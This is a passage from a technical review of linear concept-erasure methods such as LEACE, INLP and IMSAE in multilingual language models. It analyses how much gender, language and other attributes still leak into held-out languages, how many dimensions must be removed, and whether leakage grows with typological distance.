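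Some methods skip the projection and subtract the pooled difference from every member of one class, which can add information. In the three-language example, subtracting (1.94, 1.78) from the women's vectors changes the gender difference in each language from (2, 0) to about (0.06, −1.78), so gender now shows up along a direction that used to encode language. In the X-ray experiments, a similar method that regresses the embeddings on the attribute and subtracts the result raised a neural attacker's AUROC within the diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

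### How much extra source languages can help

A stratified or sequential eraser prevents leakage in the source languages, at least with plenty of data. It prevents leakage in a left-out language only if that language's class-mean difference lies within the span of the source languages' differences. We can estimate how quickly leakage should fall as that span grows.

Suppose each language's class-mean difference has a part shared across languages and a part of its own, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other language's own part. As in the earlier worked example, the classes are 3 standard deviations apart in every language, and the cosine between any two languages' differences is 0.777. The classes are equally common, and all source languages have equal weight. The table shows the resulting leakage.

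| Source languages | Left-out language, any design | Source language, pooled eraser | Source language, sequential or stratified eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Fitting the eraser on eleven source languages instead of one lowers leakage in the left-out language only from 0.76 to 0.62, and no number of languages gets it below 0.60. Extra languages help estimate the shared direction but give no information about the part specific to the left-out language. All designs do equally well on the left-out language because the closest match to its difference within the span of the source differences is their average, which pooling also removes. In the source languages, the pooled eraser gets worse as the pool grows because each language has less influence on the average.

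Real languages are unlikely to be this symmetrical. If Spanish and Portuguese share directions that other languages lack, adding Spanish to the fitting data will help more in Portuguese than it does in the table. A sequential or stratified eraser can work better than a pooled one here, because it removes the Spanish direction completely instead of averaging it with the rest.

Small datasets favour pooling. For gender, the Portuguese tweets that Shao and colleagues used have 682 training examples in one class and 134 in the other. If the data have 768 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the true difference between the class means has length 3, the error in the estimated difference would typically have length 2.6. The cosine between the estimated and true differences would then be about 0.75, so an eraser fitted on the Portuguese tweets would do no better in Portuguese than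 a well-estimated English eraser whose cosine with the true Portuguese difference is 0.777. One compromise is to move each language's estimated difference part of the way toward the pooled average, and further for languages with fewer labels.

### Iterative erasure over subsets of languages

Shao and colleagues call their extension of SAL to several source languages IMSAE (Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure). It takes a list of subsets of the source languages and repeats three steps for each subset:

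1. Add up the products xzᵀ of vector and label over all examples in the subset's languages, which gives a matrix Ω.
2. Multiply Ω by the projection built up so far, so that directions already erased drop out.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the result, keep only the directions with the smallest singular values, and add this projection to the chain.

In its general form, the list contains every non-empty subset of the languages, so there are 7 subsets for three languages and 31 for five. For their main results, Shao and colleagues first applied a projection fitted on all the languages together, then language-specific ones. They report that the reverse order worked about equally well. They compare IMSAE with a pooled eraser called FullyJoint, which is IMSAE with one subset containing every language. They object to FullyJoint for the same reason as in the (2, 0) and (0, 2) example,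 that a single pooled direction need not match any language's own.

The larger subsets probably do little for a binary attribute, because a subset's matrix Ω is the sum of its languages' matrices. Once the single-language steps have reduced each language's matrix to zero, every sum is also zero, and the steps for larger subsets have nothing left to remove. So if each step removes everything in its Ω, IMSAE is a sequential eraser, and the order of the subsets doesn't affect what it erases. Larger subsets can matter only when the steps remove fewer directions than Ω contains.

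For left-out languages, Shao and colleagues assume that every language's representations combine a few core patterns, fewer than the number of languages. Each subset then removes a different combination, and they hope that one comes close to the left-out language's. With enough source languages, this assumption would place the left-out language's difference inside the source span, which the symmetrical model above rules out. So their results could in principle show whether the assumption or the symmetrical model is closer to the truth.

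Their result tables include no recovery probe. They report a classifier's accuracy on a task and the gap in its true positive rate between two groups, which, as noted earlier, doesn't measure decodability. The closest evidence is a set of plots of mBERT's French vectors made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Male and female biographies form separate clusters before erasure and mix afterwards, even when IMSAE had no French data. But a linear probe can use a direction that such a plot doesn't show, so gender may still have been decodable.

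#### Biographies

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, over English, German and French biographies, calculated from the results for each language. A smaller gap is better. The pooled eraser and the last column include data from the language being tested.

| Model | No erasure | SAL, tested language | SAL, one other language | Pooled eraser | IMSAE without tested language | IMSAE with tested language |
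|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 18.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.1 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

By these averages, mBERT was the only model where IMSAE fitted on all languages reduced bias more than SAL fitted on the tested language alone. IMSAE tied in Mistral and did worse in Llama, although Shao and colleagues write that it did better in two of the three models. Without the tested language, IMSAE lowered the gap by 0.2 to 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 points when the language was included. It beat the average single-source eraser by only 0.2 points in Llama and 0.7 in Mistral.

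The pooled eraser's results look much like those of an eraser fitted on English alone. Shao and colleagues tested both in eight models, and in seven of them the gaps the two left in French were within a point of each other. The pooled eraser's gap in French differed from the French eraser's by a point or more in all eight. The training data contained about six times as many English biographies as French. The algorithm adds up examples without weighting the languages equally, so English probably dominated the pooled direction, as in the calculation with 86% English data.

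#### Tweets

The second dataset is for detecting hate speech in English, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese tweets. The gap is between tweeters who differ in race, gender, age or country. Shao and colleagues report 18 combinations of language and attribute for mBERT, after leaving out those with extremely unequal classes. When fitted on all five languages, IMSAE narrowed the gap in 15 combinations and widened it in 3. When fitted without the tested language, it narrowed the gap in 11 and widened it in 7, which is not much better than chance.

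The gaps moved in both directions, some by a lot. Without Spanish data, the Spanish race gap fell from 10.2 to 1.0, but without Portuguese data, the Portuguese age gap rose from 17.6 to 21.0. Including the tested language didn't always help. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Spanish age gap rose from 7.2 to 20.2 after IMSAE with all five languages. Much of this could be noise. The Portuguese test set has only 163 tweets for race, gender and age, so the gap may compare groups of around 40 tweets each, with a standard error of about 11 points.

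The English results are based on thousands of test tweets, and they suggest that the age gap doesn't track how well age can be decoded. An eraser fitted on about 30,000 English tweets raised the English gap from 9.1 to 9.5, while IMSAE fitted only on the other four languages reduced it to 0.1 without changing the hate speech classifier's accuracy. The English eraser should remove the English age difference at least as completely as an eraser fitted without English data, so the gap must have shrunk for some reason other than more complete erasure.

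#### Programming forum posts

The third dataset, MSEFair, contains posts from programming forums in English, Portuguese and Russian. The attribute is whether the author has a high or low reputation, and the task is to predict whether readers found the post helpful. The attribute and the task are closely related because upvotes determine both. The table gives the reputation gap and the task accuracy in mBERT.

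| Eraser | English gap | English accuracy | Portuguese gap | Portuguese accuracy | Russian gap | Russian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 67.5% | 16.2 | 78.3% | 18.0 | 70.0% |
| SAL, tested language | 1.3 | 63.2% | 1.4 | 58.7% | 2.9 | 58.1% |
| SAL, one other language (average) | 11.0 | 67.3% | 16.2 | 78.3% | 18.1 | 69.7% |
| Pooled | 10.7 | 67.2% | 15.4 | 78.2% | 17.7 | 69.8% |
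| IMSAE without tested language | 1.4 | 63.3% | 1.7 | 58.6% | 17.9 | 69.4% |
| IMSAE with tested language | 1.2 | 63.1% | 0.6 | 58.5% | 3.3 | 57.7% |

The pooled eraser had almost no effect in any of the three languages, although it was fitted on all three. This is the clearest published sign that pooling can fail even in the source languages. This could be because the differences point in different directions across languages, because language identity is mixed into the pooled difference, or both, but the published results don't show which.

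Where the gap fell sharply, accuracy fell too, by as much as 20 points in Portuguese. A classifier that gave the same answer for every post would have a gap of zero, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier getting worse.

On average, an eraser fitted on one language other than Portuguese left the Portuguese gap at 16.2, where it started. IMSAE fitted on English and Russian reduced the gap to 1.7, with nearly the same accuracy as an eraser fitted on Portuguese. Two directions that do nothing alone could do this together only if they were nearly parallel and the Portuguese difference lay along the small part that separates them. That is possible, but the same thing happened in English, and again in Llama and Mistral. Leaked data from the tested language in the fitting set would also produce this pattern. Until someone rules that out, these results are weak evidence that erasure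 transfers to a left-out language.

For Russian, IMSAE fitted without Russian data had almost no effect in any of the three models. Shao and colleagues suggest this may be because Russian is distant from the source languages.

### Erasing language identity

The widest published test with left-out languages erases language identity. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* introduces CAROT, a method that improves a model's answers in languages other than English by making its internal vectors more like the English ones. CAROT first uses LEACE, fitted on twelve languages, to separate out and protect the part of each vector that marks its language. As described earlier, a new linear classifier could still identify the six left-out languages almost perfectly after erasure.

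This result is hard to generalise to gender or grammatical number, partly because a left-out language is an entirely new class. Language identity also never varies within a language, so English or French data alone contain no class-mean difference to cancel. Single-source, sequential and stratified erasers are therefore impossible for this attribute, and pooling is the only option.

Language is also so easy to detect that a probe can identify it almost perfectly even after an eraser has removed most of the difference between languages. Suppose the means of two left-out languages are 20 standard deviations apart and the eraser removes 95% of the squared distance between them. The means would still be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a linear probe would tell the two languages apart 98.7% of the time. For a subtler attribute, with class means 3 standard deviations apart, the same 95%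 reduction would lower the probe's accuracy to 63%.

The result shows that varied source languages aren't enough by themselves. The twelve included English, Chinese, Greek, Hebrew, Bengali and Telugu, with the same number of sentences from each, so no single language dominated the fit. Some left-out languages had close relatives among the twelve, such as German and Dutch, which are related to English, and Ukrainian, which is related to Russian.

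## How many dimensions must be removed

Gonen and colleagues removed 100 dimensions to erase gender in each language, while LEACE removes one. Neither is the number needed to erase gender in a left-out language. Separating three easily confused counts helps in estimating that number.

### Three ways to count

With data from one language, a closed-form eraser such as LEACE needs to remove at most c − 1 dimensions for an attribute with c classes, because the differences between c class means span at most c − 1 dimensions. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) checked this numerically and found that the rank of its fitted LEACE erasers was c − 1.

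The **INLP round count** is the number of classifiers INLP trains before a new one fails to predict the attribute, or that number times the number of directions removed per round. It depends on the classifier, the stopping rule and the coordinates, as well as on the attribute.

Each language has its own class-mean differences, so an eraser that guards a c-class attribute within each of L languages needs at most L × (c − 1) dimensions. With five languages, that is 5 dimensions for gender and 85 for 18 parts of speech. If the attribute must also be unpredictable from the mixed data, where a text's language can help predict its class, the eraser needs up to c − 1 more dimensions.

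The last count is an upper bound. If the gender differences in all five languages were parallel, removing one dimension would be enough. But a fitted eraser will nearly always remove the maximum number, because every estimated difference contains noise. Suppose the true difference between the gender class means is the same in eleven languages and has length 3. With 1,000 texts per class in each language and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 dimensions, each estimate has a random error about 1.2 long. These errors point in different directions, so the eleven estimates span eleven dimensions, although the true difference spans one.

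The singular values of a matrix with the eleven estimates as columns can show whether the extra ten dimensions are real. In this example, the largest is about 10 and the others are about 1.2. If each language also had its own component of length about 1.4, the smaller values would rise to about 1.9. Recomputing the singular values after shuffling the labels within each language shows how large they get from noise alone.

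### Why INLP's count is too high

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, S and N, where the class is the sign of S. If a model stores the pair as (S, N), both INLP and mean projection finish after removing the first coordinate.

Now suppose the model stores (S + N, N) instead. This pair holds the same information, and the class means still differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection deletes that coordinate and leaves N. But the best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S, so INLP deletes the direction (1, −1). The remainder is proportional to S + 2N, and a new classifier can still use it to predict the class correctly 65% of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything left, including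 all of N.

Jin and colleagues proved that, with least-squares classifiers and unlimited data, any mixing of the coordinates makes the iterative procedure remove two dimensions instead of one, although removing one is always enough. The gap was larger in an eight-dimensional test where removing two dimensions was enough to erase the attribute. The procedure removed two dimensions when the coordinates were uncorrelated, but all eight in each of 200 trials with mixed coordinates. It removed only two again when Jin and colleagues measured directions relative to the data's covariance.

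The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor way to compare languages. If INLP takes 20 rounds to erase gender in English and 60 in Turkish, gender may be spread over more dimensions in Turkish, or the Turkish vectors may have more correlated coordinates.

Removing surplus dimensions can also change what researchers conclude about a model. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE reduced word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, but INLP, which had removed 360 dimensions, reduced it most at layer 6. They give the INLP result little weight, because removing hundreds of dimensions could by itself have caused the drop in accuracy.

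### Erasing language from vision-language encoders

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, compared LEACE with INLP at several ranks. They used MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which place images and captions in a shared space so that a user can search one with the other. Both models match images to captions much less accurately in languages such as Swahili and Telugu than in languages such as French. Han and colleagues suspected that the part of each caption's vector that marks its language interfered with matching, so they erased it.

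The attribute had 13 classes, one for each language, so LEACE removed 12 dimensions. The table gives the results for MetaCLIP-2. Retrieval is the share of 1,000 images for which the model ranks the right caption first, averaged over six high-resource and five low-resource languages.

| Removed | Language classifier | Retrieval, high-resource | Retrieval, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 78.1% | 44.1% |
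| 12 dimensions, LEACE | 3–5% | 77.5% | 43.0% |
| 12 dimensions, random | not reported | 78.2% | 43.6% |
| 12 dimensions, INLP | 96% | 78.0% | 44.2% |
| 64 dimensions, INLP | 59% | 77.3% | 42.9% |
| 128 dimensions, INLP | 47% | 77.3% | 43.8% |
| 128 dimensions, random | not reported | 76.5% | 40.9% |

Removing 12 dimensions with LEACE brought the classifier's accuracy to chance (7.7%) or slightly below, while removing 12 with INLP left it almost perfect. Even after INLP removed 128 dimensions, accuracy was between 37% and 50% across both models and the versions Han and colleagues had fine-tuned.

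The comparison is probably biased in favor of LEACE. Han and colleagues fitted LEACE on translated COCO image captions. Their main text describes language classifiers trained on COCO and tested on another corpus, XM3600, but according to a footnote, they refitted the classifier on XM3600 after erasure. If the classifier was trained on the same COCO captions used to fit LEACE, its score was bound to be near chance, however much language information remained in XM3600. Jin and colleagues call a similar result in their own tests an algebraic sanity check. INLP doesn't guarantee a near-chance score on its fitting data. Punglia and colleagues removed the differences between language averages, but language was still fully decodable when they retrained their probe on a new corpus.

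Erasing language changed retrieval by at most 1.5 points in the low-resource languages and 2.2 points in either group's average, so the linear language signal doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. The small drop from 44.1% to 43.0% after LEACE doesn't appear to be an effect of language, because removing random directions had nearly the same effect. At rank 128, random removal hurt retrieval more than INLP did, possibly because INLP's directions carry mostly language information, which retrieval barely uses, while random directions carry a little of everything.

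Han and colleagues also trained a neural network to erase language nonlinearly. A new neural classifier still identified the language 65% to 98% of the time, while average retrieval performance fell by 2 to 27 points. A large drop in performance on another task therefore doesn't show that an eraser has removed its target.

All of this concerns source languages. Han and colleagues' experiment clearly shows how rank differs between erasers, but it can't show what happens in a left-out language.

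### A model of the left-out language

A simple model can show how many dimensions must be removed. As in the previous section, each language's class-mean difference combines a shared part with a private part that is at right angles to everything else. Let their squared lengths be a² and b². Suppose there are n source languages with equal amounts of data and the same class balance, and that we know their class-mean differences exactly.

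The pooled difference is the average of the n source differences. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private parts to a vector of squared length b²/n, so the pooled difference has squared length a² + b²/n. Its dot product with the left-out language's difference is a², because only the shared parts overlap. Removing the pooled direction therefore leaves a squared distance between the left-out class means of

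a² + b² − a⁴ / (a² + b²/n).

For one source language, this is the ordinary projection of one difference onto another. As n grows, the expression falls toward its lower bound, b².

Removing all n source differences leaves as much of the attribute in the left-out language as removing only their average, as explained in the previous section. The other n − 1 dimensions erase the attribute only in the source languages.

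With the cosine still 0.777 and the class means still 3 standard deviations apart, a² is 6.99 and b² is 2.01. A new linear probe in the left-out language scores 93% before erasure, 83% after erasure with one source language, 78% with four, and 76% with an unlimited number.

### When the model fails

Related languages may share part of what the model treats as private. Suppose Spanish is the only source language, Portuguese is left out, and half of the squared length of Portuguese's private part is shared with Spanish. The cosine between their differences then rises to 0.89, and a new probe in Portuguese scores 75% after erasure. In that case, erasing with one related language would work slightly better than erasing with an unlimited number of unrelated ones.

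It also starts to matter whether we remove the average or the whole span. If we add three unrelated languages to Spanish, removing the span of all four differences lowers the probe's accuracy to 74%, but removing only their average leaves it at 76%.

Indirect evidence suggests that how closely the languages are related matters. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested methods for making language models forget data or stereotypes in one language. The effect stayed mostly within that language but partly carried over between similar ones, such as English and French. These results describe changes in the models' outputs, though, so the attribute could remain decodable in either language.

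Another weak point is the model's assumption that noise is equal in every direction within a class. In mBERT, the same assumption predicted less leakage than Gonen and colleagues found. Differences in class balance between languages would also add language identity to the pooled direction (see the previous section), so removing the average would be less effective than removing the whole span.

### What extra dimensions can do

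The source languages supply at most n × (c − 1) useful directions, but an eraser can also remove others that might contain the private part. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this helps in a related problem, where a linear map removes as much as it can of a difference between two groups but has to estimate that difference from noisy data. They assumed equal noise in every direction and no prior knowledge of where the difference points.

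In a space of d dimensions, the best dimension to remove first is the one along the estimated difference. Each further dimension removes, on average, only 1/(d − 1) of the squared difference left after the first, no matter how the eraser uses the same data to choose it. In mBERT, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 0.13% per dimension.

The same arithmetic applies to a left-out language if its private part is equally likely to point in any remaining direction. The table shows a new probe's accuracy in the left-out language, calculated from the model above with four source languages. In the middle column, the eraser removes the pooled direction first and then random ones.

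| Dimensions removed, out of 768 | Pooled direction, then random ones | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 93% |
| 10 | 78% | 93% |
| 100 | 77% | 92% |
| 384 | 71% | 86% |
| 700 | 59% | 67% |
| 760 | 53% | 56% |

After the first dimension, removing more dimensions barely lowers the recovery score until most of the space is gone, and by then the eraser has destroyed most other information too. At rank 760, even the random eraser brings the probe close to chance. A low recovery score at high rank is therefore meaningless without a random control.

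Sampling noise also leaves some of the attribute in the languages the eraser was fitted on, and removing more dimensions hardly reduces it. Aimoldin and colleagues show that mean projection, SAL and LEACE all leave the same share of the squared distance between class means on new data, roughly d/(d + κ). Here d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and κ is the true squared distance divided by the noise variance, in each direction, of the estimated difference between the means. With 768 dimensions, class means 3 standard deviations apart and 1,000 texts per class, κ is 4,500. About 15% of the squared distance then remains, and a new probe reaches 72% accuracy on fresh texts. With 10,000 texts per class, it reaches 58%.

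A sample large enough to detect a difference easily can still be far too small to erase it. In one of Aimoldin and colleagues' examples, with 256 dimensions and κ of 128, a statistical test detects the difference 99.9% of the time, but removing the best single direction leaves about two thirds of it.

More data helps only if it is the right kind. Aimoldin and colleagues applied their formula to sleep recordings from 100 people who wore a clinical device and a headband at the same time, and tried to remove the difference between the two devices in new people. Fitting on 128 segments from a single person left about 0.7 of the difference, while adding people kept reducing it. If languages behave like people, more English text will stop helping long before more languages do. The comparison is limited because they were removing a difference common to everyone, whereas the part specific to one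 language isn't shared by the others.

### Running the rank sweep

A rank sweep tests these predictions on a real model by repeating the recovery test while the number of removed dimensions grows. It can go as follows:

1. Fit a stratified eraser on the source languages and order its directions by singular value. Remove the first one, then the first two, and so on up to n × (c − 1).
2. Run INLP on the same source data to reach higher ranks, for example 30, 100 and 300. Plot it as a separate curve, because its first directions differ from the stratified eraser's.
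3. At each rank, train a new probe in the left-out language and calculate its leakage. Do the same in the source languages, on new texts.
4. At each rank, repeat the test with random subspaces of the same size.
5. At each rank, measure how much other information the vectors have lost.

The probe needs to be retuned at every rank, since the best regularization penalty for 768 dimensions may be wrong for the 468 that remain after removing 300. In their strictest test, Jin and colleagues reselected the penalty at each rank and took the data for the eraser, the probe and the final score from separate groups of source videos.

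One random subspace is a noisy control, especially at low rank. For each comparison, Jin and colleagues used 20 random subspaces and 20 more matched for variance. They also ran the iterative eraser five times on shuffled labels, to get subspaces that the same procedure could find without any information about the attribute. Erasers of equal rank can still move the vectors by different amounts, because LEACE projects obliquely. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* therefore also compares erasers by how far they move the vectors, which is a useful second axis for the plot.

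Damage should be measured on a task that has little to do with the attribute. Profession, which Gonen and colleagues used, is too closely correlated with gender. Retrieval, which Han and colleagues used, is less related to the attribute. A broad benchmark can reveal damage that does not show up on a single task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased the source or language of documents from their vectors and tested the result on MTEB, a collection of text-embedding tasks. Removing the directions of highest variance helped with some of the intended tasks but strongly degraded performance on MTEB. Damage can also differ between languages, so it makes sense to measure it in the left-out language as well as the source languages.

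Saillenfest and Lemberger found no single best rank for their own eraser. They suggest either setting a threshold for how decodable the attribute may be and removing the fewest dimensions that meet it, or plotting erasure and usefulness against rank and looking for plateaus. If you are testing on a left-out language, you have to apply the threshold to a different language set aside for tuning.

If leakage in the left-out language falls at rank 1 and then declines only as slowly as the random control, the extra directions contain nothing specific to that language. If it keeps falling faster than the control up to n × (c − 1), the source languages probably share private components with the left-out one, and a larger or better-chosen set of source languages might help. If it reaches chance only when the damage is severe, collecting labelled texts is more useful than removing more dimensions.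 Under the model's assumptions, removing one dimension estimated from 10,000 texts per class in the left-out language would lower a new probe's accuracy to 58%, while an eraser without such texts would have to remove about 700 dimensions to do the same.

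## Whether leakage grows with typological distance

In the previous section's example, Portuguese shared more of an attribute's representation with Spanish than with unrelated languages. If this sharing declines steadily as languages differ more in structure, an eraser should leak less in a close relative of its source language than in a distant language.

No published study seems to have measured leakage after erasure for many language pairs and related it to the typological distance between the two languages. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from studies of probe transfer, steering, unlearning and pretraining.

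### How URIEL measures distance

Most of these studies take their distances from URIEL. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) introduced both this database and lang2vec, a tool for querying it. URIEL describes each language with several lists of features. The syntactic features are yes-or-no properties of the grammar, such as whether articles come before the noun, and most of them come from WALS, an atlas of language structures.

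The syntactic distance between two languages is usually one minus the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. If language A has the features (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and language B has (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), each has three features and they share two, so the cosine similarity is 2/3 and the distance is 0.33. Some versions instead divide the angle between the vectors by 90 degrees, the largest possible angle. Here the angle is 48.2 degrees, which gives a distance of 0.54. According to *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024), the documentation has been inconsistent about which version lang2vec uses, so distances from different studies may not be on the same scale.

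Genealogical distance measures how closely languages are related by common descent. URIEL derives it from a family tree of the world's languages, which it converts into a list of the families and branches each language belongs to. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) criticises this conversion because it discards the tree's hierarchy. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) defines geographic distance as the distance over the earth's surface between the places where the languages are spoken, divided by the largest possible distance. Each language gets a single point, so English is placed near London and Spanish near Madrid, although most of their speakers live elsewhere.

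The three distances can differ widely for the same pair of languages. In URIEL, English and French have a geographic distance of 0.00 and a syntactic distance of 0.46, and they are far apart genealogically. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) reports that genealogical distances tend to be high and vary little. Picking one language from each family therefore doesn't guarantee a range of grammatical structures. The paper also examined the language sets used in studies that claim typological diversity. The set with the smallest average syntactic distance was English, French and Spanish, the same three languages that Gonen and colleagues used to test erasure in mBERT.

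Errors in the database matter too. URIEL puts Croatian and Serbian at a syntactic distance of 0.71, farther apart than English and French, although they are nearly the same language. Khan and colleagues' revised database gives 0.00. They also note that 31% of the languages with URIEL distances have no typological data, so their distances come from default values. Another option fills the gaps with values from similar languages, but it judges similarity partly by family and geography, so the resulting "syntactic" distance partly reflects those as well.

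### What the prediction implies

Suppose the cosine between two languages' class-mean differences falls as the languages become more distant. The table below shows how leakage then rises in the earlier worked example, where the classes were 3 standard deviations apart. The last column gives the share of the squared distance between class means that remains after erasure, which in this model is one minus the squared cosine.

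| Cosine with the source language | Leakage | Squared class distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.777 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Leakage rises steeply with distance among similar languages, then levels off. It increases by only 0.06 as the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though a language at 0.2 shares much less with the source. A sample of mostly unrelated languages could therefore show almost no trend, even if leakage does grow with distance as predicted.

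For two equally common classes with normal noise, the last column can be estimated from the probe's accuracy before and after erasure:

share remaining = (Φ⁻¹(after) / Φ⁻¹(before))²

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations between a class mean and the cut-off. In the second row, accuracies of 93.3% and 82.7% become 1.5 and 0.94, and the squared ratio is about 0.4. This ratio doesn't flatten out as early as leakage does, so it makes sense to report both.

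Distances between languages can also level off once the languages are unrelated. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, compared how far apart a translation model's encoder places languages with how different their basic vocabularies sound. The rank correlation was 0.65 within a branch of a language family but only 0.04 between unrelated families, which supplied 82% of the pairs, because nearly all unrelated vocabularies are about equally different.

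*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) found that the same mBERT dimensions often carry a grammatical property in several languages, and suggests that this overlap may be greater between typologically similar languages. But overlap between the most informative dimensions doesn't measure how much of an attribute a new probe could recover after erasure.

### Seventeen languages and 272 pairs

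Rahbar's agreement probes in XGLM-1.7B, described earlier, also show how transfer varies with distance. He applied each of the 17 probes to the other 16 languages, giving 272 ordered pairs. He measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the languages' URIEL syntactic features, with missing values filled in. On this scale, English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

Transferred probes did worse in more distant languages (r = −0.66), as predicted. But probes also did worse in their own language the more that language differed from the rest of the sample (r = −0.74). The Arabic (49.7%), Turkish (49.3%), Urdu (43.3%) and Hindi (37.5%) probes were no better than guessing in their own languages, so they can't be used to tell whether those languages share anything with others.

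Without those four languages, 156 pairs remain and the correlation weakens to −0.47, so distance explains 22% of the variance instead of 43%. A bootstrap over languages gives an interval from −0.77 to +0.18, which includes zero, but a permutation test still rejects the hypothesis of no association (p = 0.025).

Rahbar shows that we can't tell from the data whether the weak probes produced half the effect. Turkish, Urdu, Hindi and Arabic rank first, third, fourth and fifth in average distance from the other languages. Removing them leaves a narrower range of distances, which would weaken the correlation even if all the probes had worked. He tried all 2,380 ways of removing four languages. Only three other sets narrowed the range as much, and two of those weakened the correlation more.

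A lack of data is unlikely to explain the failures, since nearly every probe trained on 180 sentence pairs, and the Basque probe reached 75.5% with only 163. The Hindi score is 2.7 standard errors below chance, which suggests inverted labels or a probe that reads the wrong token. All the probes read one layer and one token position, so a different layer or position might have worked in these languages.

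The benefit of steering with another language's direction, compared with random directions of the same size, appeared to shrink with typological distance (r = −0.22). This trend is significant when the 272 language pairs are treated as independent (p = 0.0006), but not in a test that permutes the 17 languages (p = 0.155).

The pairs aren't independent because each language appears in 32 of them. If Turkish is unusual, all 32 of its pairs shift together, and a test over pairs treats this as 32 separate observations. The random directions carry no information about agreement, but their effect also rose with distance (r = +0.24), possibly because unusual languages are easier to disturb. The p-value for this correlation was 0.0002 when tested over pairs and 0.081 when tested over languages.

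The decline in probe transfer remained significant in a permutation test over languages (p = 0.0001). These results do not measure erasure, though, which depends on everything outside the transferred direction.

### How a weak probe hides leakage

The weak probes would cause a different problem in a leakage study, because the leakage formula gives meaningless values when the score before erasure is near chance. Rahbar's Arabic probe started 0.3 points below chance, so a score of 52% after erasure would give a leakage of −6.7.

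A probe that works, but poorly, is more dangerous because its leakage looks reasonable. Take a simple linear probe that estimates the two class means from n texts each and classifies a new text by its position along the line between them. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 dimensions and a true distance δ between the class means, its accuracy is approximately

Φ( (δ²/2) / √(δ² + 2 × 768/n) ).

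The second term under the root is the noise in the estimated direction. Suppose the classes are 3 apart in both a close and a distant language, and the cosine with the source language is 0.777 in the close language and 0.7 in the distant one.

| Left-out language | Training texts per class | Before erasure | After erasure | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Unlimited | 93% | 83% | 0.76 |
| Distant | Unlimited | 93% | 86% | 0.83 |
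| Distant | 100 | 82% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Distant | 20 | 69% | 60% | 0.54 |

More of the attribute remains in the distant language after erasure, but with 100 labelled texts per class, the measured leakage is smaller there than in the close language. With so few labels, the probe can find the strong signal present before erasure but misses much of the weaker signal that remains afterwards. If labels are scarcer in distant languages, as they often are, measured leakage could fall with distance even though true leakage rises.

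Giving every language the same number of training texts removes most of this bias. With 100 texts per class, the close language's leakage in this example would be 0.50, again lower than the distant language's.

Giving both languages the same number of labels doesn't help when the attribute is inherently harder to decode in one of them. Suppose both have unlimited labels. In the close language, the classes are 6 standard deviations apart and their difference has a cosine of 0.777 with the erased direction. In the distant language, the figures are 1 and 0.6. Leakage is then 0.94 in the close language and 0.81 in the distant one, which is again the wrong order. The share of squared distance between the classes that remains after erasure gives the right order, at 0.40 and 0.64. This measure also needs enough labels, because a noisy probe makes it too low.

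Something similar may have happened in mBERT. Averaged over both directions, leakage was 0.83 between French and Spanish, 0.88 between English and Spanish, and 0.93 between English and French. The closest pair leaked least, as predicted, but leakage depended almost entirely on which language Gonen and colleagues tested. It was lowest in Spanish, which had the weakest probe before erasure, and highest in English. Changing the eraser's language changed leakage by at most about 0.02. With three languages, the labels can be permuted in only six ways, so no permutation test could give a p-value below 1/6.

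### Evidence from other interventions

The strongest evidence that sharing depends on distance comes from Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They studied 15 languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, including mGPT and two Llama models. For each language, they used distributed alignment search to find one direction that controls a grammatical choice. To test the number agreement direction, for example, they ran the model on "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", swapped the component along that direction, and checked whether the prediction moved from "is" to "are". They then made the same swap in the other languages, and did the same for pronoun gender and for questions with a missing object.

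The swaps worked across languages far better than in control conditions, and less well as syntactic distance increased. This held at all nine sentence positions analysed. The statistical model gave each training language, test language and language model its own baseline, so a language that responds strongly to any intervention can't produce the trend by itself. This addresses part of the problem Rahbar found in his steering results.

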